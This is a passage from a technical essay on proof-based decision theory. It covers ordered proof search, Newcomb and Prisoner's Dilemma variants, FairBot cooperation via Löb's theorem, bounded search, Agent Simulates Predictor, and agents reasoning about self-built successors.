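|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the predictor fill the box? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Boxes taken | closed only | both | both | closed only | the default |
| Utility | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 or 1,000 |

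By level 4, each choice has led to two different utilities, so PA proves no outcome for either. If the agent's default is to take both boxes, it gets 1,000. If the default is to take only the closed box, PA can't prove that the agent will take only that box, so the box is empty and the agent gets 0. A program that always takes only the closed box gets 1,000,000, because PA easily proves what it does.

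Reversing the order of the tests does not help. At level 2 and above, the agent then takes only the closed box, finds it empty, and acts on a proof that its choice yields 0.

### Scoring unproven actions at zero

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that when an action has no proven utility, the agent should assume it yields 0 instead of giving up, and then compare all the actions as usual. The commenter's reasoning was that no value is privileged and the possibilities average out to 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, in the sense that the agent would always choose something. But he was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. Such worlds often arise from games whose players are in different positions, and he didn't want to suggest that he had a good solution for those.

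His caution was justified, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. In the Goodstein world, the rule gives action 1 a score of 0 and action 2 a score of 1, so the agent takes action 2. If we subtract 20 from every payoff, action 1 yields −10 or −15 and action 2 yields −19. The agent's preferences between outcomes haven't changed, but action 1 still scores 0, so the agent now takes it. The rule makes the agent avoid actions it can't analyse when the proven payoffs are positive, and prefer them when the proven payoffs are negative. In the bet on G, both actions score 0, so the choice depends on the agent's tie-breaking rule, which is itself a default.

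The commenter's exact wording also assigns 0 to every action without a proven *positive* utility, so an action that provably yields −1,000 scores the same as one whose utility is unknown.

A different proposal, made in response to Slepnev's 2010 algorithm, lets the agent use unproven assumptions. The agent looks for proofs of "X and A() = a together imply U() = u", where X can be any statement, and gives more weight to utilities that need only a short X. In the bet on G, X could be G or its negation. But Slepnev pointed out that X could also be a plain falsehood, which is short and implies any utility, so the weights would have nothing to do with the world. To avoid this, the agent would need some measure of how plausible each assumption is. In 2012, Fallenstein proposed assigning probabilities to logical statements and maximising expected utility.

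### When to expect a good choice

Since no default works everywhere, it would help to know in which worlds ordered search doesn't need one. Fallenstein's "fully informative" condition, under which PA proves an outcome for every action and rules out no action, covers many of these worlds. But it excludes some worlds where the agent does well, such as the one with the two bills, where an agent that tests the ten first gets the best outcome but PA rules out taking the five.

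Fallenstein therefore introduced a slightly weaker condition, calling an agent and its world "sufficiently informative" if they are fully informative or if PA proves that some action leads to the best outcome on the agent's list. Ordered search does well in both cases. If the agent and its world are fully informative, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and the search stops at the best of them. If PA proves that some action leads to the best outcome, the agent finds such a proof in its first round and gets that outcome.

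If PA rules out an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, so the condition holds. It can therefore fail only when there is some action for which PA proves no outcome at all. Applied to the worlds above, the condition gives these results:

| World | Sufficiently informative? | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Two bills, testing the ten first | yes | 10 |
| Bet on G | no | 10 or 0, depending on the default |
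| Bet on consistency, testing action 1 first | no | 0 |
| Bet on consistency, testing action 2 first | yes | 10 |
| Goodstein sequences | no | 1 |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs | no | 0 or 1,000 |

The condition correctly fails for the bet on consistency when the agent tests action 1 first. PA proves an outcome for action 2, but the missing theorem about action 1 is enough to make the condition fail. The agent may still do well when the condition fails. In the bet on G, for example, the agent does well if its default happens to be right.

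A positive result is less reliable, because the condition detects missing theorems but not misleading ones. For example, Fallenstein's world that penalises action 1 if PA rules it out is fully informative, yet the agent gets only 5 there.

An agent with a provability oracle could check the condition before it acts. It could then recognise that it has no basis for a choice in the bet on G, but it would still have to choose.

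## How far stronger axioms help

An agent that finds no usable proof in PA could look for one in a stronger system. In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that, for a large class of worlds, some stronger system always lets ordered search get the best possible outcome. Kenny Easwaran, Nate Soares and Fallenstein had earlier found a version of this result for agents with a limit on proof length. The version for agents with a provability oracle is simpler, and the level-by-level method applies to it directly.

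### Problems in which only the action matters

The theorem covers provably extensional problems, those for which PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same utility. This condition formalizes the idea of a "fair" problem. In terms of levels, the utility at each level must depend only on the action the agent takes at that level.

A problem meets this condition if the world program runs the agent but never tests what anyone can prove about the agent. The world program may still test what PA proves about other matters. The bet on PA's consistency, the choice between the two bills, and the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem therefore all qualify.

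Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses proofs doesn't qualify. Suppose one program always takes only the closed box, while another does so if PA is consistent and takes both boxes otherwise. Since PA is consistent, both programs take only the closed box. But PA can prove this only about the first program, which gets 1,000,000, and not about the second, whose box is empty and which gets 0.

### The optimality theorem

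By Fallenstein's theorem, every provably extensional problem has a true axiom φ such that ordered search in PA+φ (PA with φ added) gets the best outcome any agent can get.

The proof uses a very informative axiom, φ. For each action a, let f(a) be the utility of a program that always returns a. The axiom states the value of f(a) for every action. For the two bills, it would be "a program that always takes the five gets 5, and a program that always takes the ten gets 10". Let a* be an action for which f is highest.

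1. No agent can get more than f(a*). Whatever action an agent takes, it gets the same as the program that always takes that action.
2. PA+φ proves "A() = a* implies U() = f(a*)". If the agent takes a*, it does the same as the program that always returns a*. The problem is provably extensional, so the two get the same utility, and φ gives its value.
3. The search therefore stops at this theorem, unless it has already stopped at another theorem, "A() = a implies U() = u", with u at least as high as f(a*).
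4. In either case the agent takes the action in the theorem. PA+φ proves only truths, so the agent really gets the utility in the theorem. By step 1, this is exactly f(a*).

The agent never needs its default action, because step 2 guarantees that the search succeeds.

To use the theorem in this form, the designer must already know a lot. In the bet on the undecidable sentence G, the axiom would have to settle whether G is true, and a designer who knew that could write a program that always makes the winning bet. The proof does show that ordered search has no other weakness on these problems, because once the agent has the relevant facts, no spurious proof can keep it from using them.

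### A consistency axiom is enough

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. It compares an agent that uses ordered search with a rival that also learns about the world only through provability. If the first agent's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what utility the rival gets, the first agent does at least as well.

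Suppose the system proves that the rival takes action b and gets v. Because the problem is provably extensional, the system also proves "A() = b implies U() = v". Ordered search either stops at this theorem or stops earlier at one that gives a utility of at least v. The agent therefore only needs to predict a rival to match it, and doesn't need a complete table of actions and utilities.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that a strong enough consistency axiom always suffices for problems written entirely in provability logic, with no undecided letters such as G, so the designer doesn't need a special axiom for each one. The truth value of a formula without such letters settles as the levels rise, so if φ is true, it holds from some level n upwards. PA+n then proves φ, and ordered search in PA+n gets the best outcome. The logician George Boolos had already published the fact that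 these truth values settle. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for the version of the agent that plays chicken.

The required n depends on how deeply the world program nests its provability tests. If the program contains no such tests, PA is enough. If it tests what PA proves, but never what PA proves about provability, then PA+1 is enough. Each further layer of nesting raises the required n by one.

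The bet on PA's consistency, which action 1 wins if PA is consistent and action 2 wins if it isn't, has one layer. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10" in one step. For an agent that uses PA+1 and tests the bad action, action 2, first, the levels are:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is PA consistent? | no | yes | yes |
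| Is PA+1 consistent? | no | no | yes |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent uses PA+1, so it ignores level 0, where action 2 would pay 10. At level 1 its system is still inconsistent, so its first test succeeds and it takes action 2, which pays 0. From level 2 upwards, this payoff of 0 rules out a proof that action 2 yields 10. The agent then tests action 1, finds the proof it needs and wins the bet.

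Consistency axioms don't help with the bet on G, since G remains undecidable when we add them. They don't help in the world with the Goodstein sequences either. The claim that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 implies that PA+n is consistent for every n, so no PA+n can prove it without proving its own consistency. Fallenstein's first theorem still covers both worlds, but in both the designer has to add the missing fact itself as an axiom.

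### Evil problems

For each problem, the theorem gives a system strong enough for it. No single system is strong enough for every problem, though a designer would prefer one.

The argument goes back to *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post by drnickbone about timeless decision theory (TDT), a close relative of UDT. The post describes worlds that simulate a TDT agent and use its choice to set the payoffs. A TDT agent might object that it doesn't know whether it is the simulated agent. drnickbone answers that the world could reveal the source code of both agents, and that each version of TDT would then do worse than some other agent on a problem designed for that version.

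Fallenstein turned the argument into a proof in provability logic. Choose any agent, and let B() be its program for the case in which it is itself the player in the following world:

```
def U():
    if A() == B(): return 5
    return 10
```

This is the chosen agent's "evil" problem. B() reasons about a world that runs B(), but only inside provability tests, so the fixed-point theorem in *A primer on provability logic* guarantees that B()'s action is well defined. The problem is also provably extensional, meaning that the player's utility depends only on the player's own action, because B() always gives the same output.

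If the chosen agent is the player, A() and B() are the same program and the utility is 5. A program that always takes the other action gets 10. So every agent does worse than some very simple program on its own evil problem.

The levels show how this fits with the optimality theorem. Let the chosen agent use ordered search in PA, and let it test action 1 before action 2:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
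|---|---|---|---|
| First test that succeeds | "action 1 yields 10" | "action 2 yields 10" | "action 1 yields 5" |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1, and PA+2 can prove this because it holds from level 2 upwards. An agent that uses ordered search in PA+2 can therefore prove that action 2 yields 10 in this world, so it takes action 2 and gets 10. But the PA+2 agent has an evil problem of its own, on which it gets 5. An agent that uses PA+4 can win on that problem, but it fails on a further one.

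A designer might try to end this sequence by adding the consistency axioms for every n at once. Ordered search in the combined system gets the best outcome on every problem the improved theorem covers. The theorem doesn't cover this agent's own evil problem, because describing what the agent does requires a test for provability in the combined system, which formulas about provability in PA can't express.

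How much this counts against an agent depends on which of Fallenstein's two ways of judging it is used. One is to replace the agent with another program, and by that standard the agent does badly, since another program gets 10. The other is to ask whether the same agent could have done better by acting differently. It couldn't have, because U() compares the agent's output with itself, and PA proves that the utility is 5 whatever the agent does. Under Fallenstein's test for an onlooker, both actions also lead to 5.

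A commenter on Fallenstein's proof offered a different defence for cases where a rival wins by working out what the chosen agent does. Such a rival has to think for longer than the chosen agent, so it isn't surprising that it does better. The world in effect contains a question that is slightly too hard for that particular agent, which could do as well as the rival if someone told it the answer. This fits Christiano's version of the theorem, in which an agent matches any rival it can predict.

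These defences excuse the agent's choice, but they don't help a designer decide which agent to build. It is also risky to reply that such worlds merely reward irrationality. As drnickbone noted, causal decision theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem, which supporters of TDT and UDT consider fair.

### When the world predicts the agent

Each evil problem defeats one particular agent, and a stronger agent can win it. But stronger axioms may not help at all if the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent. In Newcomb's problem with a proof-based predictor, ordered search can't get the 1,000,000 with any PA+n. Suppose the agent tests taking only the closed box first. It takes only that box at levels 0 to n, where all its tests succeed. At level n+1, it appears to have a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, because it has not taken both at the one level its system considers,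 so it takes both. PA therefore can't prove that the agent takes only the closed box, and the predictor leaves the box empty. Increasing n only moves the failure to a higher level.

Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a more general obstacle, which doesn't depend on ordered search. It uses two worlds in which an agent has two possible actions:

```
def U1():
    if PA proves "A() = 1": return 10
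    return 0

def U2():
    if PA proves "A() = 2": return 10
    return 0
```

An agent gets 10 in the first world if PA proves that it takes action 1, and 10 in the second if PA proves that it doesn't. A program that always returns 1 gets 10 in the first world, and one that always returns 2 gets 10 in the second, but no agent that learns about its world only through provability tests can get 10 in both.

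1. To win in the first world, the agent must take action 1 at every level, since PA proves only what holds at every level. In particular, it must take action 1 at level 0.
2. To win in the second world, it must take action 2 at level 0, for the same reason.
3. At level 0 every provability test succeeds, whatever the test is about. The agent's action depends only on the results of its tests, so it takes the same action at level 0 in both worlds.

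The agent therefore loses in at least one of them. Stronger axioms make no difference, because at level 0 the tests for provability in PA+n all succeed too. A program could win in both worlds by comparing the text of the world program with a stored copy, but this would work only in worlds that its designer had anticipated.

LaVictoire disliked the name "modal UDT" because UDT, as a philosophical idea, is supposed to handle predictors well, and the formal version doesn't do so here.

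A natural response is to give the predictors a stronger system. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* replaces PA with PA+100 in the same two worlds. The original proof no longer works, because it relies on PA's inability to prove its own consistency, and PA+100 proves that PA is consistent. The commenter concluded that an agent could now win both worlds by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also proposed a general rule for N actions and N worlds, where each world pays if PA+M proves that the agent takes a particular action. Some agent should win all N worlds exactly when M is at least N − 1.

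The level method doesn't support this. PA+M proves what holds from level M upwards, so the predictor's test succeeds automatically at levels 0 to M, and all N worlds pay 10 at those levels. An agent that knows its world only through proofs about the payoff can't tell the worlds apart, so it takes the same action at level M in all of them. To win in a given world, it would need to take that world's favoured action from level M upwards, so it can win in at most one world, however large M is. A stronger predictor could help only if the worlds also differed in some way the agent could detect at lower levels.

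### An agent that strengthens its axioms as it searches

Ordered search has another limitation that a stronger system might remove. When the agent's first test fails and it moves on to the second, reasoning from that failure would be useful, but PA can never prove that a search for a proof in PA fails.

The escalating agent avoids this by using ordered search but looking for proofs in a stronger system at each test, starting with PA+1, then PA+2, and so on. Each system has an axiom stating that the earlier ones are consistent, which can allow a later search to prove that the earlier searches failed.

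Suppose this agent's utility is a simple function of its action and what a predictor, PA+m, proves about that action, where m is larger than the number of searches the agent makes. LaVictoire conjectured that PA+m would prove which action the agent takes, and that the agent would take the best action given that the predictor is right. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that both claims are false.

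The counterexample to the first part rewards the agent for surprising the predictor:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA+100 proves "A() = 2": return 10
        return 0
    return 5
```

The escalating agent first looks for a proof that action 1 yields 10, but finds none. If it found one, it would take action 1, and PA+100 would have to prove the false statement that it takes action 2. This is impossible because PA+100 is sound. The agent also can't find a proof that action 2 yields 10 or that action 1 yields 5, because acting on either proof would make its conclusion false. It then finds the easy proof that action 2 yields 5, and takes action 2.

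This argument uses the soundness of PA+100, which PA+100 can't prove. The levels show what PA+100 has to allow for:

| | Levels 0 to 100 | Level 101 | Level 102 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does PA+100 "prove" that A() = 2? | yes | no | no |
| Action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Although PA+100 has many more axioms than the agent uses, it can't predict the agent in a world that contains a test for what PA+100 proves. PA+100 is inconsistent up to level 100 and appears to prove there that the agent takes action 2, so action 1 yields 10 and the agent takes it. PA+100 can prove that the agent takes action 2 only if the agent takes it from level 100 upwards, and the agent doesn't. PA+102 would predict the agent correctly in this world. But if the world program used PA+102 for its own test, the agent would take action 1 up to level 103, and PA+102 would fail too. The same thing happens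 with ordinary ordered search in PA.

The second counterexample swaps the two payoffs for action 1:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA+100 proves "A() = 2": return 0
        return 10
    return 5
```

With two actions, this is Fallenstein's world that penalises action 1, with PA+100 in place of PA. A program that always returns 1 again gets 10, but the escalating agent gets only 5. To prove that action 1 yields 10, the agent would have to rule out a proof in PA+100 that it takes action 2, which would require proving that PA+100 is consistent. Its first search uses only PA+1, so that search fails, as do the next two. The fourth finds a proof that action 2 yields 5.

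Here the predictor is right. The agent takes action 1 only at levels 0, 1 and 3, so PA+100 proves that it takes action 2. The agent still chooses poorly, because an agent that takes action 1 and is correctly predicted gets 10. As in Fallenstein's world, ordinary ordered search in a system stronger than the predictor's gets 10 only if it tests action 1 first.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests adding every true Π₁ statement to PA to get a predictor that is always right about such agents. A Π₁ statement says that a property holds for every number, where a program can check the property for any given number. "No number encodes a proof of X" is a Π₁ statement, so the predictor would know about every search that fails. PA can already prove that a successful search succeeds by checking the proof found. The predictor would therefore know the result of every search and could work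 out the agent's action. However, no computer program can list all the true Π₁ statements.

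## Time limits on the search and agents who predict each other

No computer can consult an oracle, so any real agent must eventually stop searching, and so must any program that tries to predict it. Under these limits, proof search has one clear success, which is that programs can use it to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cooperation between programs with different code

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues prove that two FairBots with different code also cooperate with each other.

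1. □A → B and □B → A, by the code of the two programs.
2. If □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold, from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The proof doesn't depend on the programs being alike, so they can be written in different programming languages and even use axioms that contradict each other. A FairBot that searches in PA+1 cooperates with one that searches in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because both systems contain PA, which is enough for the proof. Earlier programs for this game cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one player's code made both defect.

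FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and its axioms are sound.

The result depends on which move needs a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* describes a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which looks more trusting than FairBot. Let X be "CUPOD defects against CUPOD". CUPOD defects if it finds a proof of X, so □X → X is provable, and by Löb's theorem so is X. Two copies of CUPOD therefore defect against each other if they search far enough.

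FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this extra proof in PA+1, because FairBot defects against such a program only when its own proof search fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

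No program does best against every opponent, however. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with the constant defector. PrudentBot defects against the constant defector, which helps it against other opponents but leads TrollBot to defect against it.

### How long the search has to be

Suppose FairBot searches only through proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects against everyone. Two copies playing each other cooperate if k is large enough, though it might seem that each would wait for the other until both searches ran out. Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

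The copies do cooperate once k is large enough. This follows from the main theorem of Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. If PA proves, for all k at once, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, and f grows fast enough, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

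How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof PA needs to show that another proof of a given length exists. Critch expects the two lengths to be roughly proportional in practical theorem provers, in which case f would only have to grow faster than the logarithm of k. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k itself, which grows far faster than the logarithm.

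The logarithm appears because it takes about log k digits to write down the number k. Critch's proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem and counts characters along the way:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but more slowly than f.
2. Quining gives a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
3. The usual steps show that L(k) is true for every large k. This is a single proof of fixed length that covers all these values at once.
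4. To get a proof of L(k) for one particular k, PA only has to insert that number, which adds about log k characters. For large k, the result fits within g(k).
5. So L(k) has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

To protect an agent from spurious proofs, the search limit must be small enough to exclude them, but FairBot needs a limit large enough to include this argument. The theorem guarantees that some threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

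Critch also proves that two different programs cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and both search limits are large enough. Each program has to search further when its opponent's code is longer. An opponent with limit n has to contain the number n in its code, so proofs about that opponent get longer as n grows.

Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited searches in this way, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* considers it unclear whether existing logic is adequate for every agent of this kind. Even simple pairings can be difficult. The outcome of FairBot against CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it by a transposition argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

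Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. If both have the same limit, the swap also turns a proof that CUPOD cooperates into an equally long proof that FairBot defects. If FairBot found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, CUPOD would find the swapped proof and defect, making the conclusion of FairBot's proof false. Sound axioms can't prove a false statement, so FairBot finds no such proof, and CUPOD's search fails for the same reason. FairBot therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their framework in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each proof, but some of their results still depend on an open question about proof length.

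Programs can also cooperate without searching for proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result. With a small probability, they act without running it, which prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld, who studied this method, argues that it takes less computation than proof search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* replies that proof search can take less computation if it first tests the statements that would close the loop between the two programs.

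### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a route to cooperation that is simpler than Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if PA proves □(□X → X) → X, then PA proves X. The proof needs no specially constructed sentence:

1. X → (□X → X), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □X → □(□X → X), from line 1 and the first two rules for boxes.
3. □X → X, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□X → X), from line 3 and the first rule.
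5. X, from line 4 and the assumption.

To use the lemma, let X be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X". When every member follows this rule, the lemma's assumption holds, so everyone cooperates, whatever the size of the group.

The lemma doesn't apply directly to FairBot, whose code gives only □X → X. For programs with an oracle, the new rule is no more powerful than cooperating on a proof of X, because PA can use Löb's theorem to show that □(□X → X) and □X are equivalent. The advantage is a shorter argument that needs neither quining nor the third rule for boxes, which leaves fewer steps to account for when the search is limited.

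### Why two utility-maximising searches can prove nothing

FairBot tests a single statement that its designer picked for this game, but a proof-searching agent needs a theorem about the utility of each action. If its opponent is searching for the same kind of theorem, such a theorem may not exist.

Consider two agents that use ordered search in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They have provability oracles, so time is not the problem. The only difference between them is that the first agent tests cooperating before defecting and the second tests defecting first. The level-by-level method gives:

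| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates | default |
| Second agent | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates | default |
| First agent's utility | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | depends on the defaults |
| Second agent's utility | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | depends on the defaults |

The first four levels cover all four outcomes. By level 4, each action has led to two different utilities for each agent, so PA proves no outcome for any action. If both agents default to the first action on their lists, as in Soares and Fallenstein's version, the first agent cooperates and the second defects. The first agent gets 0 because of the order in which it tests its actions.

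Two agents that test their actions in the same order cooperate, because they act alike at every level and PA can prove it. But their cooperation depends on having nearly identical code, a requirement that FairBot avoids. An ordered-search agent also doesn't do well against FairBot, which rewards provable cooperation just as the proof-based predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards provably taking only the closed box. In both cases, the agent has to use its default.

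One could instead give every agent a FairBot-like test. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both designers would pick mutual cooperation as the outcome to look for. Suppose, however, that two programs want to make the same choice, x or y, but the first prefers x and the second prefers y. Each looks first for a proof that the other will choose the option the searcher prefers, then for a proof that the other will choose the alternative, and matches whatever it proves. At level 0 the first chooses x and the second y, and at level 1 they swap. From level 2 on, neither can prove what the other does. If both had looked for the same outcome first, they would have reached it by Löb's theorem, but the theorem gives no way to decide which outcome to look for first.

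Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. They note that programs like FairBot turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining but don't provide a way to solve it. They expect more trouble with three players, who might have to divide a prize that they lose if no majority agrees on a division.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Being able to find more proofs can also make an agent poorer. One example is Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010 and Slepnev published the following year in *Example decision theory problem*.

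In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it works out whether the closed box is full and treats the answer as settled. Taking both boxes then yields 1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. A program that always takes only the closed box would get 1,000,000.

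*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. The predictor uses the stronger system ZFC but searches only proofs up to some length N. It fills the closed box if it proves that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent uses ordered search in PA with no limit on proof length.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it step by step and prove what the predictor does.
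2. If the box is full, PA proves that it is full, and so proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent looks for this outcome first, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that it is empty. The best outcome the agent can prove is then 1,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes both.
4. ZFC proves that PA is sound, which allows the predictor to go through the first three steps in a short proof. It concludes that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the closed box empty.

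The agent's extra power causes the failure in step 1. Tracing the predictor takes a long proof, which a more limited agent would not find. Once the agent finds it, the theorem "taking only the closed box yields 0" follows, and the agent has no reason to leave the second box behind.

The post also reverses the two searches, so that the agent uses ZFC with a limit of N and the predictor searches PA without a limit. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the agent can prove that if PA proves it takes only the closed box, then it does. The agent's search is finite, so PA can also prove how the search ends and what the agent does. The agent can therefore give a short proof that the closed box is full exactly when it takes only that box.

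| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor | all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | 1,000 |
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | all proofs in PA | 1,000,000 |

An agent with an oracle can't win against this PA-based predictor, whichever PA+n the agent uses. The agent in the second row wins because its search is limited, so PA can prove what it will do. Stronger axioms help the agent here because they let it trust the predictor, but a longer search hurts it. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* uses an idea of Jessica Taylor's to reconstruct the failure with oracles of different strengths, so the result doesn't depend on details of proof length.

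### Two agents with unequal time

Drescher credited the idea to earlier discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Wei Dai and others. In Dai's example, which he reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, two UDT agents play the game once. Agent A has to decide within 10^100 steps of computation, while agent B has 3^^^3 steps, which written with ordinary exponents is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s.

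While B is working out the consequences of its two moves, it will probably find a proof of A's move that works by simulating A. With A's move fixed, B gets more by defecting, so it defects. If A can foresee this, it defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Because B has more computing time, it ends up treating A's move as fixed, as causal decision theory does, which leads to the same mutual defection.

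Dai's proposed remedy, UDT2, lets an agent choose what program to become and how long to think before becoming it. A could turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. B can still simulate A, but it will then find that A has become K and will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B's best choice is therefore to become K too, and both cooperate. Dai said he was not very happy with UDT2. He had no precise formulation of it, and it depends on the same unspecified "math intuition module" as his original theory.

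Two more of Dai's examples show that the time an agent takes, or how predictable it is, can matter more than its final choice. In one, the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and puts a million dollars in the closed box only if the agent has chosen that box alone by then. The agent can compute for 10^200 steps, but it loses the million if it takes more than 10^100 to decide. In the other, a predictor puts a million dollars in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent has slightly more computing time than the predictor and does best if its choice is hard to predict.

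An agent may be unable to decide quickly even if it knows it should. Suppose the predictor simulates it for N steps, where N is a large random number with no short description. The world program has to contain N, so any proof that quotes the program is longer than log N. Going through all strings up to that length takes more than N steps, so an exhaustive search reaches a useful proof only after the simulation has ended.

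### Is the problem fair?

Several readers of *Example decision theory problem* thought the agent had done nothing wrong. One called the problem ill-posed because a predictor should depend only on the agent's strategy, meaning what it does in each situation, and not on how the agent arrives at it. Another thought the problem was contradictory because the prediction is treated as correct when working out the predictor's action, but as independent of the agent when working out the agent's action. A third pointed out that the problem didn't specify what happens if the predictor finds no proof.

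In the formal version, both programs are completely defined, the predictor has a rule for when it finds nothing, and its prediction is correct. This answers the objections about contradiction and missing detail. The objection about strategies is harder to dismiss, because the payoff does depend on what others can prove about the agent, and LaVictoire and Herreshoff's theorem shows that no agent of this type can satisfy every such predictor. But cooperation between FairBots depends on the same kind of fact, so excluding these problems would also exclude the main success of proof search.

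Another objection is that the predictor has an unfair "epistemic advantage", because it has an axiom stating that the agent's axioms are consistent and the agent has no such axiom about the predictor's. The agent can't have a matching axiom, since two systems that each prove the other consistent would both be inconsistent. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggested that this might justify taking both boxes, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter was still worried that the agent can prove that taking only the closed box yields 0 but not that it yields 1,000,000, and would have been less troubled if it could prove both or neither.

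Slepnev replied to such objections that arguing about a problem's assumptions rarely leads anywhere. He said it took him a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept rejecting its assumptions instead of working out what followed from them.

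## Why an agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does

The agent that used ZFC could win 1,000,000 from a predictor that searched in PA, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. An agent has no such advantage over a program that uses the same axioms as it does, and it meets such a program whenever it considers rewriting itself. It then has to decide whether to hand over control to a successor, which may be an edited copy of itself or a new agent that it builds.

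This decision has the same form as the earlier ones. The world program runs A(), and if A() chooses to build, the world program goes on to run the successor's code, B():

```
def U():
    if A() == build: return what B()'s action is worth
    return 5
```

To justify building the successor B(), the agent has to prove a theorem about the utility of "build", which depends on what B() does. If B() also chooses by searching for proofs, the agent must prove something about the results of a proof search much like its own.

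### Why the agent has to argue from the successor's design

The agent could try to work out exactly what B() will do. Backward induction, a standard method, finds the best action for every situation that could arise at the last step, then for every situation at the step before, and so on back to the present. An agent that plans this way has already computed the choices of all its future versions, so those versions can hardly be more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein and Soares make this point in a January 2015 MIRI report on self-improving agents.

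Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff compare the agent's position with that of the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer. The programmers couldn't predict its move in every position, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it searched for winning moves. An agent likewise has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, without computing its choice in each situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than a human.

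The agent's proof can use general claims about all of the successor's actions, but not a claim that names the action the successor will take. For example, the agent can read in the successor's code that its motors start only after it has checked a valid proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a program that rewrites itself based on proofs. Its software has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment, while a proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software. The proof searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the initial software, including the proof searcher itself.

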